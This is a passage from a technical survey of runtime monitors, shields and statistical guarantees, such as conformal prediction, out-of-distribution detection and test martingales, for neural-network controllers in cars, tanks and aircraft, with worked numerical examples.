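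For the second network, Prebet and colleagues made the front car brake hard more often during training, started most runs inside the invariant, and assumed the brakes always deliver 5 metres per second squared. They also shrank the network to two layers of 16 units, because the search time grows exponentially with size. The smaller network completed 1,000 sampled runs without a crash, but NCubeV still found thousands of states from which it crashed.

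These results are compatible because NCubeV searches all states in the invariant, including those that random runs rarely reach. Having no crashes in 1,000 independent runs means, with 95% confidence, that the crash rate is below about 0.3% for starting states drawn in the same way. The larger crash counts are the number of counterexamples that led to a crash, not how often the car would encounter them, so they do not show that the second network drives worse than the first.

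Some of the crashes were artefacts of the simulator. In 181 cases in default traffic and 40 in the braking scenario, the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, which the proof rules out. The simulator uses Euler's method, which moves cars in small time steps, and these crashes disappeared when the steps were finer. In a simple version of the method, the car travels at its old speed throughout each step. A car that brakes from 20 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared then needs 41 metres to stop with ten steps per second and 40.1 metres with a hundred, instead of the correct 40. In almost all of the 221 cases, the network itself still crashed with the finer steps, so its errors were real.

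### What a relaxed model monitor still certifies

Justified speculative control lifts all restrictions when the last step does not fit the model. Early experiments showed that, because the highway-env simulator departs from the model, this would effectively have switched the shield off in most of the state space. Prebet and colleagues therefore relaxed the model monitor to check only whether the current state satisfies the invariant J.

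With exact readings, a satisfied relaxed monitor still establishes that J holds at that moment, and therefore that there is no collision. It also implies that the car will remain safe, provided that the physics follows the model from then on and the shield restricts the network. The full monitor provided evidence for that condition by rejecting every step that did not fit the model. The relaxed monitor provides no such evidence, and the evidence available in this simulator is against the condition. The authors write that the shield "provably" avoids the crashes, which is true of the car in the specification, but the zero crashes in highway-env are a test result.

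Suppose the brakes deliver 1.5 metres per second squared instead of the 3 that the model guarantees. In the earlier example, J holds at a distance of 32 metres, but a car with these brakes would need more than 98 metres. The full monitor would detect the weak brakes the first time the car used them, perhaps far from any danger. The relaxed monitor stays satisfied until the distance is too short even for brakes that meet the guarantee.

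The looser monitor for the tank does not have this weakness because, unlike a check of J alone, it still tests whether water came in faster than the last command specified.

The relaxed shield also switches off outside J, so the network may then choose any action, including accelerating when the car is already too close. Even a harmless excess can trigger this. The simulator sometimes produced speeds slightly outside the permitted range, and the experimenters had to widen the range in the check to keep the shield active. A safer design would probably brake whenever J fails, without claiming a guarantee.

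Prebet and colleagues attribute the mismatches to the simulator, because a written specification supported their model. They note that such a specification may not always exist. Without one, engineers who find a mismatch have to decide whether to correct the model or the simulator. For a car on a real road, they can only correct the model.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that corrects parts of the model during operation. In one of the paper's examples, a train that receives the command u accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The safety proof holds for any valid bounds on them. The shield starts with cautious bounds and tightens them as it measures the actual acceleration.

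Suppose the strongest braking command is 1 metre per second squared, and the shield is given only the bounds that θ is at least 0.5 and φ at most 0.1. The guaranteed braking rate is then 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so a train at 20 metres per second needs 500 metres to stop. If measurements establish that θ is at least 0.8 and φ at most 0.05, the rate is 0.75 and the distance falls to 267 metres. Because the measurements are noisy, the certificate holds only with a stated probability. It also assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution of known width and that θ and φ stay constant. If the brakes fade as they heat up, bounds from earlier measurements may be wrong.

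### Replacing the controller

A proof by VerSAILLE applies to one set of weights, so engineers must repeat the search after retraining the network. An override or a shield certifies the closed loop without examining the network, so its guarantee may still hold if engineers replace the network. Wan and colleagues, who also proved the α + β + δ bound for situations that look alike, determine when it does.

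In their setting, the monitor fixes a set of admitted actions before each decision. The controller proposes an action, and the system executes it if it is in the set and uses the fallback otherwise. An action counts as "unsafe" here if it has no certificate of safety. The theorem states that, in the worst case over all controllers,

```
probability of executing an unsafe action
    = probability that the admitted set contains an unsafe action
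```

The left side cannot be larger than the right, because the system executes a proposal only if it is in the set. It can be as large, because a controller with access to the true state could propose an unsafe action whenever the set contains one. A limit on the risk of executing an unsafe action therefore holds for every controller if and only if the same limit holds for the probability that the admitted set contains an unsafe action.

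The "only if" concerns unsafe actions, not accidents. An action without a certificate may turn out to be harmless, so a system can avoid accidents even if its admitted set fails the condition. The theorem's upper limit on the probability of an accident over a whole run is the sum of the error probabilities at each decision, plus the probability η that the proof about the plant and fallback does not apply. With an error probability of one in ten million per decision and five decisions per second, the limit for an hour of operation is 0.0018 + η.

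The tank's formula satisfies the condition. At a level of 9, it admits every flow from −1 to 0.5, all of which are safe in a tank that follows its model. Engineers can replace the network during operation, even with one designed to defeat the monitor. A worse network will trigger the fallback more often, but the check will still reject every unsafe flow.

### Checking proposals one by one

Some monitors do not determine a set of safe actions. They test each proposal with a method that sometimes errs, such as a handful of simulations or a second network trained to recognise danger. Suppose the test wrongly passes an unsafe action 5% of the time. A planner whose proposal fails usually submits another one, and the system executes the first that passes. If all the proposals are unsafe and the tests err independently, the probability that one gets through after k tries is 1 − 0.95ᵏ:

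| Tries | Probability that an unsafe action passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

Planners that generate many candidates, including those based on language models, normally retry after a rejection, even when they are not trying to deceive the monitor. If the tests are not independent, the chance that at least one of ten errs can be anywhere from 5%, when they all err together, to 50%, when their errors never coincide. The 5% applies to a single test and does not limit the risk of the whole procedure.

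Wan and colleagues recommend confining the uncertainty to the estimate of the state. Suppose a monitor calculates a range that has a 95% probability of containing the tank's true level, and admits only flows that are safe for every level in that range. Every admitted flow is then safe unless the range is wrong, which happens 5% of the time. Retrying no longer increases the risk, because the monitor checks every proposal against the same range. Over a long run, the ranges must all be correct, which requires a stricter calculation than 95% for each decision.

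The separation also requires that the controller cannot bypass the monitor. VeriPhy's assumption about protected memory serves this purpose. A rule that waives the check when the network reports high confidence is a less obvious bypass, because a network that always reported full confidence would never be checked.

The proof about the plant must hold for every controller too, with the same limit η. Suppose engineers measured a car's braking rate while the network driving it braked early and gently. A new network that brakes late and hard may overheat the brakes, so that they no longer deliver the rate in the model. The monitor would still apply its formula correctly, but the formula would be based on measurements taken when the car braked earlier and more gently.

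## Sensors whose error has no proven bound

Suppose engineers replace the float in the water tank with a camera and a neural network that estimates the level from each image. The contraction-safe controller still needs a bound on the sensor's error. But the network's error depends on glare, fog on the glass and the shadows of people walking past, and engineers cannot list every image that a level of 9 might produce.

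In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) write the output of such a network as the true quantity plus an error v. The camera then matters only through v, and a bound on v would be enough to apply the theorems with a fixed Δ. A worst-case bound usually requires assumptions that are hard to defend, so engineers instead estimate how probable each hidden state is, how probable it is that a proof's assumptions hold, or how often the error exceeds a given size.

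### The risk given the observations

*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) gives the example of an aircraft approaching a runway that a maintenance vehicle may cross. A perception module reports whether the vehicle is to the right of the runway, in the middle or to the left, and it is sometimes wrong. The monitor has a *Markov model* of the scene, which gives the probabilities of moving between states and of each report in each state. It uses the reports so far to compute a *belief*, a probability for every state the vehicle may be in.

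The vehicle starts on the right, and one step later it is equally likely to be on the right or in the middle. The module reports "middle" with probability 3/4 if the vehicle is there and 1/3 if it is still on the right. If the report is "middle", Bayes' rule gives

```
P(middle) = (1/2 · 3/4) / (1/2 · 3/4 + 1/2 · 1/3) = 9/13 ≈ 0.69
```

The monitor then weights the risk in each state by the probability of that state. Suppose the chance of a collision within the next few steps is 0.2 from the middle and 0.05 from the right. The risk given the reports is 0.69 · 0.2 + 0.31 · 0.05, or about 0.15, and the monitor raises an alarm if this exceeds a chosen threshold.

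With a threshold of 0.2, "satisfied" means the probability of a collision is at most 20%, given these reports and this model. That is much weaker than a proof that J holds, because a collision can follow a satisfied check even when every premise holds. But this monitor can account for how rarely a sensor sticks, which a sound monitor has to ignore.

Some events have no known probability, such as whether the vehicle's driver will decide to wait. Junges and colleagues leave these choices open in the model, and the monitor reports the highest risk that any combination of choices could produce. This takes a lot of computation because each combination leads to a different belief. They construct models with 2n + 1 states in which the monitor has to track 2ⁿ beliefs. Ignoring improbable states to reduce the work can cause errors. In one of their examples, a monitor that drops a state with a probability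 of 1/4 would assign the next observation zero probability, even though it can occur. They instead copy the model once for each observation and send every path that contradicts the observations back to the start. The risk then becomes an ordinary reachability probability, computable in polynomial time.

The model also has to describe how errors in successive frames depend on one another. Suppose a runway is occupied half the time and a network is wrong in 10% of frames. If the network reports a clear runway in three frames in a row, the probability that the runway is occupied is 0.1³/(0.1³ + 0.9³), or 0.14%, provided the errors are independent. If a dirty lens makes the network wrong in all three frames or in none, the probability is 10%, the same as after one frame. Junges and colleagues' framework allows the sensor to have states of its own, such as "lens dirty", but the modeller has to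 anticipate them.

### Intervals learned from simulation

In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026) learn the model's probabilities by counting transitions in simulated runs, where the true state is available. Counts from a limited number of runs are uncertain, so they give each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value, which produces an *interval hidden Markov model*.

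An *ideal monitor* uses the true probabilities to compute the expected risk given the observations. A monitor is *cautious* if its output is never lower than the ideal monitor's, for any sequence of observations. Even the ideal monitor may output a low risk just before an accident, because it does not observe the hidden state. A low output from a cautious monitor therefore does not rule out a violation.

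Their small example has three states. State s₀ looks blue, and s₁ and s₂ both look orange. The system starts in s₀ and must avoid s₂. From s₀ it moves to s₁ with probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and to s₂ with probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The monitor looks one step ahead, and the system cannot reach s₂ from s₁ in one step, so the risk is 0 in s₁ and 1 in s₂.

Suppose the monitor observes blue, then orange. The system is now in s₁ or s₂, and the monitor cannot tell which. It chooses the probabilities within the intervals that make the risk as high as possible:

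```
0.7 · 0 + 0.3 · 1 = 0.3
```

If the true probability of moving to s₂ is 0.2, the ideal monitor outputs 0.2, so the learned monitor's 0.3 is cautious. If the true probability is 0.4, the ideal monitor outputs 0.4, so the learned monitor underestimates the risk.

Skurka and colleagues' proof of caution therefore has a premise: the true system must be one of the Markov models that the intervals allow. It must have the same states and observations, and each of its transition probabilities must lie in the learned range. Their learning rule does not ensure this. Suppose the range for the move to s₂ starts at 0.01–0.99 and counts as ten earlier observations. If the simulated system visits s₀ 100 times and moves to s₂ 20 times, the new limits are

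```
(10 · 0.01 + 20) / (10 + 100) = 0.18
(10 · 0.99 + 20) / (10 + 100) = 0.27
```

After 10,000 visits and 2,000 such moves, the range would be 0.1998–0.2008. A frequency from 10,000 visits typically differs from the true probability by about 0.004, four times the range's width, so the true value would probably lie outside it. Skurka and colleagues prove that the limits converge to the true probability as the number of samples tends to infinity, but the range can exclude that value at every finite sample size. The simulator's probabilities may also differ from the real system's, and more simulated runs would not correct that.

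In the experiments, the learned monitors were nevertheless cautious most of the time. Skurka and colleagues compared them with two model-free monitors, which learn to predict risk directly from observations. One was a regression, and the other was a neural network whose outputs they validated with conformal prediction, a statistical method explained below. The table gives the share of unsafe cases that each monitor missed, then the share of safe cases in which it raised an alarm. Both are averages over all alarm thresholds from 0 to 1. Even the ideal monitor misses so many unsafe cases because almost nothing triggers an alarm at thresholds near 1.

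| | Ideal | Learned intervals | Regression | Conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | 0.725 / 0.164 | 0.713 / 0.174 | 0.748 / 0.165 | 0.383 / 0.503 |
| Airport, some variables withheld | 0.713 / 0.167 | 0.675 / 0.197 | 0.754 / 0.172 | 0.317 / 0.591 |
| Snakes and ladders, some variables withheld | 0.689 / 0.043 | 0.671 / 0.053 | 0.866 / 0.063 | 0.506 / 0.493 |

The interval monitor stays close to the ideal one, with a slight bias toward raising alarms. The regression misses more unsafe cases. The conformal monitor misses the fewest but raises an alarm in about half or more of the safe cases, which Skurka and colleagues attribute to its being designed for systems without randomness.

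In a scenario where one robot has to evade another, a monitor with single learned probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half the cases, while the interval monitor, which uses ranges instead, almost never did. The ranges helped most in situations that the simulation rarely reached, because they stayed wide there and kept the estimated risk high. Single probabilities based on a few samples sometimes made a dangerous situation look harmless.

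The results were worse when the premise clearly failed. When some variables were withheld in the game of snakes and ladders, the learner had the wrong set of states, and at some thresholds its monitor missed more unsafe cases than the ideal one. Size is also a limit, since every learned monitor was far from the ideal one on an airport model with 10,760 states.

### Confidence in the assumptions

*Confidence composition*, an older approach that Ruchkin and colleagues proposed in 2021, keeps the safety proof and estimates how likely its assumptions are to hold. Engineers first write the safety condition as a logical formula over assumptions, for example "the level started in the verified range *and* the camera's error is at most 0.2". With two redundant cameras, the formula might contain an "or".

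Each assumption gets a monitor that outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. The engineers *calibrate* the monitor on recorded data, so that the assumption holds about 80% of the times the monitor outputs 0.8. A rule then combines the confidences. For two assumptions joined by "and", the simplest rule is to multiply, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. For "or", the corresponding result is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.72 = 0.98.

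The proof shows that the system is safe whenever the formula is true, so the probability of safety is at least the probability of the formula, and a cautious estimate for the formula is also cautious for safety. But the product of the two confidences can overstate the probability of the formula, even if each confidence is off by at most 0.05. If the monitor displays a product of 0.72, each confidence must be at least 0.72, so each assumption holds with a probability of at least 0.67. If the assumptions are independent given the combined confidence, both hold with a probability of at least 0.67², or about 0.45. Ruchkin and colleagues' theorem guarantees no more than that in this case.

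Multiplication itself assumes independence. Ruchkin and colleagues describe this as conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violations. That is correct for "or", but for "and" it is the wrong way round:

| Probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 | Independent | Failures coincide | Failures never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| At least one holds | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

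If fog blinds both cameras at once, the chance that at least one works falls from 0.98 to 0.90, so the monitor's estimate is too high. If two assumptions must both hold and the same event violates both, the chance that they hold is 0.80, not the 0.72 obtained by multiplying their probabilities, so the product understates safety. The product overstates safety when the two assumptions tend to fail at different times.

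Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems, each with two assumptions joined by "and". In the *mountain car* problem, a car with a weak engine has to gather speed in a valley and climb a hill within 110 steps. In half of the settings the hill was steeper than the proof assumed. The second system was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, and in about a third of its runs a fin got stuck. The table gives the probability that a monitor assigns a higher confidence to a randomly chosen safe case than to an unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5:

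| | Mountain car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor of the starting or current state | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Monitor of the fit between model and motion | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of both | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Rule learned by a Bayesian method | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The product predicted safety better than either monitor alone. The Bayesian rule did better still for the underwater vehicle, but the rule needs joint data from both monitors. The proof's assumptions were also relevant to actual safety, because when they failed, the car succeeded in only 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in only 6%.

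The product's weak point was that it overstated the chance of safety, by 18 percentage points in both systems in the worst range of outputs. A more cautious calibration removed this overstatement for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the car, because one of the car's monitors became less cautious at its highest confidences, where caution matters most. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a monitor as an early warning, not to make the final decision about safety.

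### A sensor bound from calibration data

*Conformal prediction* produces a number that can stand in for Δ, and it works for any network. The engineers collect n images for which they know the true level, for example from a float that they install temporarily, and record the size of the network's error on each. For a tolerated failure rate α, they sort the errors and take as Δ the one at position

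```
⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉
```

where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, this is 100 · 0.95 = 95, so Δ is the 95th smallest error.

If the error on a new image and the 99 calibration errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that the hundred errors were equally likely to occur in any order, then the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration error only if its rank is between 96 and 100, which has a probability of at most 5%. This argument requires no assumption about how the network works or the shape of the error distribution.

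Guaranteeing a small failure rate takes a lot of data. With α = 0.05 the method needs at least 19 calibration errors, and with α = 0.001 at least 999. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the bound is infinite. For a failure rate of one in a million, engineers would need 999,999 images with known levels.

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, who use the method to predict failures of an aircraft and a self-driving car in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2023), stress that this coverage is *marginal*, meaning that it is an average over cases and not conditional on the case at hand. Suppose 90% of images are taken by day, when the camera's error never exceeds 0.2, and 10% are taken at night, when the error exceeds 0.2 half the time. A Δ of 0.2 then covers 95% of images overall but only 50% of those taken at night, so an operator cannot rely on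 the 95% figure at night.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set of 99 errors may contain few large ones and produce a bound that is too small. If the errors are independent and come from one distribution, the 95th smallest covers at least 95% of future cases for little more than half of calibration sets. The 98th smallest does so for about 96% of them. For this reason, *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a larger error in the sorted list as its bound, which requires the stronger assumption that the errors are drawn independently.

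### From one image to a whole run

Theorem 4 uses the sensor bound at every reading. With a reading every two seconds, a bound that fails on 5% of readings would fail about 90 times an hour.

One remedy is to divide the tolerated failure rate among the readings. For a run of 90 steps with an overall α of 0.05, each step gets 0.05/90, and a finite bound then requires at least 1,799 calibration runs. Treating each run as a single case requires fewer runs. The engineers record the largest error in each of 99 runs and set Δ to the 95th smallest of these maxima. If the runs are exchangeable, every reading in a new run stays within Δ with probability at least 95%. This holds however the errors within a run depend on one another.

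Such a bound can be very large, because each run is scored by its worst moment. Geng and colleagues reduce it by dividing the possible states into regions and calculating a separate bound for each. If the bound for region 1 fails in at most 3% of runs and the bound for region 2 in at most 2%, then one or both fail in at most 5% of runs, the sum of the two.

They tested this on the mountain car, with a network that estimates the car's position from images. They blurred the images, which made the network much less accurate in some positions than in others. They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps, using half for calibration and half for testing, and used the error bounds to calculate the ranges of all positions the car might reach. With seven regions, the widths of these ranges added up to 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best method that varies the bound by time instead of position. The bounds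 held throughout 95.2% of the test runs, close to the target of 95%, but the verification took 256 hours of computing, compared with 48 for the other method.

In the tank, if the other premises of Theorem 4 hold, a Δ for whole runs gives a certificate that the monitor is satisfied throughout although J fails at some reading in at most 5% of runs. This 5% is a share of all runs, so a run with a satisfied monitor can have a less than 95% probability of being safe. For example, if the monitor raises an alarm in 90% of runs, up to half of the remaining runs could be unsafe.

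### When someone alters the images

Conformal prediction says nothing about an attacker who changes images in order to mislead the network, because such images are not exchangeable with the calibration images. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, describe a safety filter for this case. It assumes that the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, and it calculates a range of possible states in two steps:

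1. A verification tool computes bounds on the network's output for every image within ε of the one received. The original image is among them.
2. The filter widens this range by e, the largest error the network makes on unaltered images.

For a camera on the tank, the first step might give 8.9–9.2, and with e = 0.2 the level would lie between 8.7 and 9.4. The filter lets the controller's command through if it is safe for every state in the range, and otherwise replaces it with the command that has the best worst-case outcome. Unlike a fixed Δ, the range widens with how much small changes to the image can alter the network's output.

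Rober and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated aircraft that taxies along a runway and steers by images of 8 × 16 pixels. An attack with ε = 0.021 drove the unprotected aircraft off the runway. With the filter, the aircraft stayed on the runway, and each step took about 0.03 seconds to compute. For a few metres, the range of possible positions extended beyond the runway's edge. There the filter applied the sharpest possible right turn, which was the safe direction from every position in the range.

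The proof holds only if such a direction exists. If the range were so wide that the aircraft might be near either edge, no single turn would be right for every position. The robot that cannot tell which side of a corridor is blocked has the same problem. Rober and colleagues note that the filter has to check during operation that such a direction exists, because the width of the range depends on the image.

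Rober and colleagues assume that engineers can determine and verify the remaining error e in a calibration stage after training. The tool proves a bound on how far an attack can move the network's output, but not on how far the output was from the truth before the attack. If e comes from conformal prediction, the guarantee against attacks is only as strong as that statistical bound.

Other methods have the same gap. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a *perception contract*, a simplified description of the network that must allow all of its actual outputs and still be precise enough for a safety proof. The network's developers can check whether it satisfies the contract only by testing it on data. These tests have to include bad conditions. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) added noise to the distances that a simulated humanoid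 robot's safety filters received, and collisions increased sharply with one of the filters even at low and medium noise.

### Calibration and operation

Suppose the tank's owner runs it more at night, so that half the images are night images instead of one in ten. This covariate shift raises the share of errors above 0.2 from 5% to 25%, so the sensor bound from the original calibration no longer has the coverage the certificate states.

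In Geng and colleagues' experiment, a network trained on sharp images performed badly on blurred ones, but the bounds from conformal prediction still held because the calibration images were blurred in the same way as the test images. Such bounds can hold on inputs unlike the network's training data, provided that the calibration data contains the same kind of inputs.

The controller can cause such a change itself. Suppose the engineers collect calibration images while the old controller keeps the tank nearly full, and obtain Δ = 0.2. The contraction-safe controller uses this Δ to keep the level lower, so the camera now records levels that were rare during calibration. If the network is less accurate there, Δ is too small. A new calibration would change Δ, which would change the levels again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes this circular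 dependency for a robot among people or other vehicles that react to its movements. In *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025), the first calibration uses a controller without safety margins, and the other agents behave differently once the margins are in place.

If the engineers can bound the change, they can allow for it. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) carries a guarantee from one controller to the next by calculating the largest shift that the update can cause. In the tank, if the new controller can increase any error by at most 0.05, a Δ of 0.25 is enough. This works for changes that result from the engineers' own design, but they have no comparable bound for changes in the weather.

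When engineers know the new mix of cases, they can give the calibration errors different weights. For the tank, each night image would count five times as much as before. This is easy with only two kinds of image, but in general each weight is the probability of an image in operation divided by its probability during calibration. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such ratios are hard to evaluate for high-dimensional data, which includes images. Adaptive methods avoid the ratios by adjusting the bound after each failure. According to *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers*, these methods generally give no probabilistic guarantee for control, and they also require the true value to be known afterwards.

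The statistical Δ thus replaces an assumption about the sensor with the assumption that operation resembles calibration, and this assumption needs its own monitor. After the engineers remove the temporary float, that monitor has no true levels from which to calculate the network's errors, so it has to check whether new images still resemble the calibration images.

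## Testing whether deployment inputs still match the training data

Without the float, a monitor can still compare images from the tank's camera with the calibration images. It can check whether a single image is unusual or whether the stream of images as a whole has changed, and the two checks may give different results. At the second hospital, half the photographs of skin lesions are blurred instead of one in ten. No single photograph is unusual, since the training data included blurred ones, but the classifier's error rate rises from 7.5% to 17.5%. Conversely, one photograph of a lesion under a fingernail may be unlike anything in the training data even though the rest of the stream has not changed.

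### Scoring a single input

*Out-of-distribution detection* is the task of deciding whether one input comes from the training distribution or from some other one. The simplest methods compute a score from the network's own outputs and raise an alarm when it falls below a threshold. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, list several such scores. A classifier computes a number f for each class and answers with the class whose number is largest. The *softmax score* converts these numbers into shares that add up to 1 and takes the largest share. The *energy score*, given here in its simplest form, depends on how large the numbers are overall:

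```
softmax score = largest exp(f) / sum of all exp(f)
energy score  = log(sum of all exp(f))
```

A classifier might compute 2 for "melanoma" and 0 for "benign" on one photograph, and 10 and 8 on another. The softmax score is 0.88 for both, because it depends only on the difference between the two numbers. The energy scores are 2.1 and 10.1, so a monitor that raises an alarm below 5 flags only the first photograph. This alarm is reliable only if the network computes small numbers for unfamiliar photographs, which ordinary training does not enforce because it includes no such photographs.

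Engineers can set the threshold so that, for example, 95% of held-out training photographs pass. This fixes the false alarm rate at about 5%, but it does not determine how many unfamiliar photographs also pass. To measure that, engineers need a collection of unfamiliar photographs, and the result applies only to the kinds in that collection.

### Monitors inside the network

Other monitors read the values of the network's inner units, or neurons. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor that records which neurons in a layer were on or off for each training input. In operation, it raises an alarm if the current pattern is not in the record. A simpler version stores only the smallest and largest value that each neuron took during training.

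Small changes in light between camera images can cause false alarms. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, accounts for these changes when building the monitor. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2a − b) from the brightness of two pixels, a and b. A training image with a = 3 and b = 1 gives the value 5. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, the value can range from 4.7 to 5.3, and the monitor stores this range. For deep networks, verification tools compute such ranges, and any error makes the range too wide, not too narrow.

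Cheng proves that an input within the chosen distance of a training input never raises an alarm, so every alarm comes from an input farther than that from all the training inputs. Cheng calls this guarantee sound, but it does not ensure that an input the monitor accepts is close to a training input. For example, an image with a = 10 and b = 15 also gives the value 5, so the monitor accepts it although it looks nothing like the training image. Monitoring more neurons helps only partly. If one training image gives two neurons the values 0 and 0, and another gives them 10 and 10, the version that checks each neuron against its smallest and largest training values also accepts 0 and 10, a combination that never occurred in training.

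In a laboratory test, Cheng ran these monitors on a network that computes waypoints for a vehicle on a small race track. The best ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of images, and the robust version on 0.125%. At ten images per second, that would be one false alarm every 16 seconds for the ordinary monitor and every 80 seconds for the robust one, if the false alarms did not cluster. The robust version detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as the ordinary one. Some other monitors raised no false alarms, but they also gave few warnings of any kind.

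*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) proposes a two-part statistical guarantee for a network whose monitor checks every input. The first part is the monitor's confidence in classifying an input as safe or unsafe, and the second is the probability that the monitor can classify a future input with confidence.

Some newer monitors are themselves trained. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) describes a neural network that monitors another by using its activations as input, adding about 15 milliseconds per image. Such a monitor depends on its own training examples, so anyone relying on it has to check whether the current inputs resemble those examples.

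### What familiar inputs alone can teach

Better scores cannot remove every difficulty, because the detector is trained only on familiar inputs. Fang and colleagues call out-of-distribution detection *learnable* if a single method, given enough training examples, comes as close as desired to the best available detector for each pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs cannot be reliably learned from training data alone when the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose 20% of the training photographs are dim, all unfamiliar photographs are dim, and the two kinds of dim photograph are indistinguishable. A detector that accepts dim photographs misses every unfamiliar one, while a detector that rejects them raises a false alarm on 20% of the familiar ones. If 5% of the photographs in operation are unfamiliar, accepting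 dim photographs misclassifies 5% of all photographs and rejecting them misclassifies 19%. If half are unfamiliar, the error rates are 50% and 10%. The training data contains no information about the share of unfamiliar photographs in operation, so no method can learn from it which detector is better. Fang and colleagues prove that learning fails in this way whenever the distributions overlap and, for each kind of input taken alone, some available detector would make no errors.

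Excluding overlap is not enough either. Fang and colleagues' second impossibility theorem has three conditions:

- For every possible input, some available detector would reject it.
- There is no limit to how many different inputs a detector may accept.
- The class of detectors has a finite *VC dimension*, a standard measure of flexibility that is finite for most neural networks.

For fully connected networks, and for detectors that apply the scores above to them, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are about 10³⁰⁸ greyscale images of 8 × 16 pixels. In the simplest case, the class of detectors must include almost every way of dividing them into familiar and unfamiliar.

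Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ask which further assumptions would help. They also distinguish whether the required number of examples has a limit known in advance or depends on the distribution:

| Assumption | Learnable? | Limit known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | no | no |
| A gap larger than τ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | yes | if the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
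| No overlap, and one of the distributions has a sufficiently smooth density | yes | if the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and the familiar inputs fill a convex region | not in two or more dimensions | no |
| The same, and the familiar inputs also have a density | yes | no, even in a region of limited size |

The method accepts an input only if no unfamiliar distribution that fits the assumptions could have produced it. If the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is larger than τ, it accepts exactly the inputs within τ of some training example. The monitor is then sound for the claim "this input is not from an unfamiliar distribution", because every unfamiliar input is farther than τ from all training examples. It raises many false alarms at first, and fewer as the training examples fill the region of familiar inputs.

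Soundness depends on τ, just as the contraction-safe tank depends on Δ, and familiar inputs alone cannot establish it. A gap is plausible when a classifier for photographs of animals and vehicles receives images of handwritten digits, but much less plausible between an ordinary mole and a rare tumour that looks like one. Fang and colleagues regard detection in cases like the tumour, called "near" detection, as an open question, and conclude that no single detection method will work everywhere. Even where the gap is real, the classifier can still give a wrong answer for a photograph accepted as familiar.

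### Betting against "no change"

A change in the mix of inputs shows up only across many inputs. A monitor that runs for years needs a statistical test that accounts for repeated use, because the chance of a false alarm grows with each test. If an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate is run every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent tests is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

A *test martingale* is the running balance of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true. For the skin-lesion photographs, the hypothesis is that each one is blurred with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The gambler suspects that the probability is now 0.5 and proceeds as follows:

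1. The balance starts at 1.
2. If the next photograph is blurred, the balance is multiplied by 0.5/0.1 = 5.
3. If it is sharp, the balance is multiplied by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56.
4. When the balance reaches 100, the monitor raises an alarm.

The bet is fair because, if nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 0.1 · 5 + 0.9 · 0.56 = 1. If the photographs are blurred, sharp, blurred, blurred, sharp and blurred, the balance after each one is 5, 2.8, 13.9, 69.4, 38.6 and 193, so the alarm comes at the sixth photograph.

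*Ville's inequality* limits the chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed, the probability that the balance *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. The proof assumes that the gambler stops on reaching 1/α. Stopping does not make a fair game favourable, so the average balance stays at 1. If the gambler has reached 1/α by some time with probability p, those cases alone contribute at least p/α to the average at that time, so p/α ≤ 1 and p ≤ α. If the monitor raises an alarm when the balance reaches 100, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the monitor runs and however often someone checks it.

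Few changes are as easy to name as blur. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, bet on a more general quantity, which comes from conformal prediction. They give each example a strangeness score, such as the size of the model's error on it, and compute the share p of all scores so far that are at least as large as the newest one. If the examples are exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 (the method breaks ties at random). The gambler multiplies the balance by

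```
1 + ε(p − 0.5),   where ε is −1, 0 or 1
```

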